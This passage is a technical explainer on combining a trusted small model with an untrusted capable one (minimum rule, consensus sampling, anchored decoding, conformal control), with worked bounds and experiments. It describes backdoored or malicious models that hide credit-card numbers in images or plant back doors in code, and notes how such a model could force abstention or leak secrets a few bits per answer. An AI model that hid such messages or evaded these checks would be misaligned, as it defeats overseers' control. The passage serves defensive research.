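Z is now the overlap between the models. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. In the running example, the minima are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.4.

### The bound and why it fades

Every harmful output has an unscaled probability of at most S(x). Adding these up over a harmful set H and dividing by Z gives

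P(H) ≤ S(H) / Z,

and the same holds with L in place of S. Suppose S produces harm once in 1,000 answers. With an overlap of 0.5, the combination does so at most twice in 1,000 answers, however harmful L is. With an overlap of 0.01, the limit is one answer in ten, and at 0.001 there is no guarantee at all.

The guarantee fades because the minima are rescaled to sum to one, however little probability the models share. In the earlier example with a refusal, a harmless answer and a harmful one, each model almost never gave the other's preferred harmless output. The minima are 0.000001 for the refusal, 0.000001 for the harmless answer and 0.001 for the harmful one, so the rule gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 88% for the geometric pool.

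A rule can offer a better guarantee of this kind only if it sometimes gives no answer. Suppose a rule always answers and never gives any output more than c times its probability under either model. Then P(x) ≤ c·min(S(x), L(x)), and summing over all outputs gives 1 ≤ cZ, so c is at least 1/Z.

The minimum rule preserves unanimity but is not externally Bayesian. Updating divides each model's distribution by that model's probability for the evidence, which can change which model has the smaller probability for an output. With the earlier evidence (1, 1, 0.5), pooling first gives (0.29, 0.57, 0.14) and updating first gives (0.35, 0.52, 0.13). The rule also fails marginalisation, because merging outcomes before taking the minimum can increase the overlap.

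### Near access-freeness

The bound comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, which uses both the minimum rule and the earlier geometric pool. It defines a model as b-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, the model's output distribution diverges by at most b bits from that of a model trained without the work. If the divergence is the largest log ratio between the two distributions, the model's chance of copying the work is at most 2^b times the other model's chance of reproducing it by accident. Training two models on separate halves of the data and applying the minimum rule gives b = −log₂ Z, which is the bound above in bits.

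Copying a long work by accident is so unlikely that even a huge multiple of that probability is small. In one experiment, researchers added many copies of two images to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a model trained on the result reproduced them. A filter then rejected any image that was more than 2^500 times as probable under this model as under either of two models trained on half the data. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy. The paper estimates that an accidental copy would have a probability of about 2^−7,680, which is still tiny when multiplied by 2^500.

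Harmful conduct is different because its probability need not shrink as the answer gets longer. If S complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, a probability of about 2^−10, an allowance of 10 bits would leave no guarantee.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The protection covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not a series of prompts or a single prompt built from a work's unprotected ideas.

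### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a security hole in a long program or a secret message encoded in a picture. They assume that there are k models and that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The program must be able to draw outputs from each model and compute each model's probability for any output. It then works as follows:

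1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

With S and L from the running example and s = 1, the program accepts the first token with probability 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and the second with probability 0.2/0.25, or 80%.

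The chance of drawing an output in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest. A round therefore returns a harmful output no more often than the s safest models do on average, and R rounds give

P(H) ≤ R × (average harm rate of the s safest models).

Overlap determines how often the program abstains but does not affect this bound. If Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities, the chance of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R. In the three-answer example, one round with s = 1 gives the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and abstains 99.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

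If most of the models are safe, the others cannot force the program to abstain every time. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this below 10% takes 22 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 22 times the safe models' average. But with only S and L, and only S known to be safe, L can make the program abstain every time by writing things that S never would.

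The main experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. The table shows the results for 30 prompts.

| | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
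| 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. In that case the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are compatible with these rates given how few prompts were used. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't measure how much independently trained models overlap.

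### The same limit applies to skill

Consensus sampling treats all models alike, but a developer who pairs S with L usually knows which one to trust. The program can then draw an answer from L and accept it with probability min(1, β·S(x)/L(x)), where β sets how far L may depart from S. This acceptance test also comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. After a rejection, the program can let S answer instead of abstaining. L's accepted answers contribute at most β·S(x) to the probability of any output x, and S's own answers contribute at most S(x), so

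P(H) ≤ (β + 1)·S(H).

This holds for any amount of overlap, and the program always returns an answer. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the harm rate is 0.2%. Nearly all the other answers are refusals, so L adds almost nothing.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes another use for the leftover probability. Its imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human demonstrator gives it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. This keeps the answers good, but only while a demonstrator who can give good answers is available.

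The bounds for the minimum rule and consensus sampling hold for every set of outputs, so neither method needs a definition of harm, but the bounds also limit how often the combination gives correct expert answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and S gets each step right with probability 0.5 and L with probability 0.95. S solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and L solves it 36% of the time. With β = 1, the combination solves it at most twice in a million attempts. To match L, β would have to be about 375,000, and the bound would then keep harmful answers below 1% only if S gave fewer than one in 37 million.

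The guarantee is therefore useful only for harms that are much rarer under S than the skills the developer wants from L. Kalai makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. If today's models fail perhaps 5% of the time, a guarantee of at most ten times that rate is little use. But an aligned model should almost never hide a secret message in a picture, so even a large multiple of that rate would be acceptable.

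The password program is a less extreme example of this drawback. S writes a working program 10% of the time and L 80% of the time.

| | Working, clean | Working, back door | Broken, harmless | Broken, harmful | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, always answering | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
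| L·S/S₀ | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |

The proxy-tuning formula, L·S/S₀, produces more working programs and less total harm than the minimum rule. But it has no guarantee, and it failed completely when S could not recognise the back door. In that case S gave each working program a probability of 0.05, and L·S/S₀ produced the back door half the time. One round of consensus sampling produces the back door 5% of the time and the clean program 5% of the time, because it blocks whatever S rarely writes.

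Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback as unavoidable, since the only brilliant model could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that looked like the most elegant design available when the US standards agency approved it. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had planted a back door in it.

### Filling the gaps left by abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which aims to remove abstention without relying on one trusted model. It keeps the rejected outputs and returns one of them if all R rounds fail. In simulations with attacker-controlled models, the original algorithm abstained in 72% to 83% of runs and the new one never did. On average, a safe model wrote the answer in 77% of runs, up from 13% with the original.

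That measure counts every abstention as a safety failure. It also counts any answer from an unsafe model as unsafe, even when the safe models were just as likely to write it. The theoretical bound is weak too, because it adds (1 − Z)^R times the harm rate of the answers taken from the rejected outputs. The paper treats this term as negligible because R can grow, but with an overlap of Z = 0.01 and R = 10 rounds, the factor is 0.90. The guarantee is then almost uninformative about the cases in which the original algorithm would have abstained. Falling back on S is safer, provided the developer knows that S is safe.

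### Short answers and long texts

Overlap is easiest to achieve when there are few possible answers. Suppose S refuses a request with probability 0.9 and L with probability 0.2, and the only alternative is to comply. The overlap is 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3, so five rounds of consensus sampling with s = 1 would abstain 17% of the time. If both models approve a payment with probability 0.9 and otherwise reject it, the overlap is 1.

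Differences in wording can hide such agreement. If S approves with "Yes" 80% of the time and "Approved" 10% of the time, L does the reverse, and both otherwise decline in the same words, their texts overlap by only 0.3 even though their decisions overlap by 1. The minimum rule fails marginalisation, which means its result depends on whether equivalent wordings are combined before or after it is applied. A program can therefore recover more of the agreement by asking for a verdict in a fixed format, or by adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings before applying the rule.

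The overlap can be tiny for long texts. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so the overlap is at most the normaliser of an equal-weight geometric pool over whole texts. If the normaliser is 0.95 at every token, as in the earlier example, the overlap is at most 0.36 for a 20-token refusal and 0.0000002 for a 300-token answer. Consensus sampling would need millions of draws to produce one such answer.

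Applying the minimum rule token by token avoids the repeated draws, but each rescaling weakens the guarantee. If the two models' overlap is 0.95 at every token, a 300-token text can be about five million times as probable as under S. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* measured this weakening for pairs of small language models trained on separate halves of one dataset. The average allowance per token was 13% of the next-token entropy for 125-million-parameter models and 7% for 350-million-parameter models. The combinations also predicted text slightly better than the individual models did. The models in each pair shared a design and a source of data, so an aligned small model and a capable large one would probably overlap less.

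Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a central limitation. They point out that small differences need not accumulate over a long text, because a good model tends to continue the punctuation style already in use. They also suggest building overlap around a small model that is too weak to plant subtle harms. Large models could give it short hints or check its finished answers. The small model still writes the text in both cases, but neither idea removes the trade-off. A hint changes the prompt, so an untrustworthy large model could choose one that misleads the small model. With checking, if the small model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, sampling until one passes the check can multiply its rate of hidden harm by a million.

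### A small safe model and a 70B model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested this pairing directly, with copying as the harm to prevent. They trained TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, only on openly licensed text and used it to restrain Llama 3.1 70B. At each token, the method considers the distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the small model's is within an allowance, and chooses the one closest to the large model's. The solution is a geometric pool whose weight changes from token to token. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the large model seems to have memorised the prompt, the method deducts from the allowance at the start, because most copying begins early in the continuation.

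The table shows the best results among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. CP-Fuse balances closeness to both models, and TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the small model.

| | Share of claims in biographies that were correct | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 |
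| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 |

The combined model therefore used knowledge the small model lacked, and it generated text only about 1.1 times slower than the large model alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that a small safe model can restrain a much larger one without losing most of the larger model's usefulness.

However, the guarantee behind it was very loose. The smallest allowance He and colleagues tried was 0.1 per token, or 20 over a 200-token text. As a worst-case limit, this would let an output be at least a million times as probable as it is under the small model. That may rule out copying a long passage, but it would not rule out a harmful answer that the small model gives once in 1,000 attempts. The main method limits only the average divergence, which is an even weaker guarantee. A worst-case version produced a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual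 accuracy.

### Setting the limit from data

A developer who can measure harm doesn't have to rely on the worst case. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) rescale min(L(x), β·S(x)) and choose β using a set of S's outputs scored for harm. The program raises β in small steps, reweighting the scored outputs each time to estimate the new combination's harm rate. It stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the next unseen output being harmful, exceeds the user's tolerance. The guarantee covers the average harm rate over all prompts, with a small extra term for how much β would change if one example were replaced.

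The method was tested on a task that imitates the design of biological molecules, where "harm" meant proposing an invalid sequence. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposals from a 14-million-parameter model became invalid. The method kept the rate of invalid proposals under control, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts.

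The allowance is much smaller for rare harms. If S gives 1,000 harmless answers and the tolerance is 1%, the next output's allowance caps each answer's probability at about ten times what S gives it. An answer that S writes once in a million attempts would therefore still be very unlikely, appearing at most about once in 100,000. The method also needs someone to recognise harm in the examples, which is impossible for the hidden harms that consensus sampling addresses.

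### Harms that the models share

All these guarantees are relative to the safe models, so they don't protect against a harm that every member produces. If S and L both give a dangerous answer 20% of the time in the same words, their agreement makes the program more likely to accept it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. The method works better against back doors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models.

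They reply that models from different groups, trained by different methods, are less likely to fail in the same way. It may be more realistic to expect some models in a collection to be safe than to certify any one of them. They also say that the method must be combined with other safety training.

The reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with the need for overlap, since differences that make S and L less likely to share failures also make them less likely to agree on a long text. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Training S on L's outputs would increase their overlap, but S could learn L's faults along with its style.

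Some harms also build up over many answers. Under consensus sampling with three rounds, an unsafe model can leak at most two bits per answer. Each credit card number in the image experiment took up 67 bits, so 34 answers could be enough to leak one.
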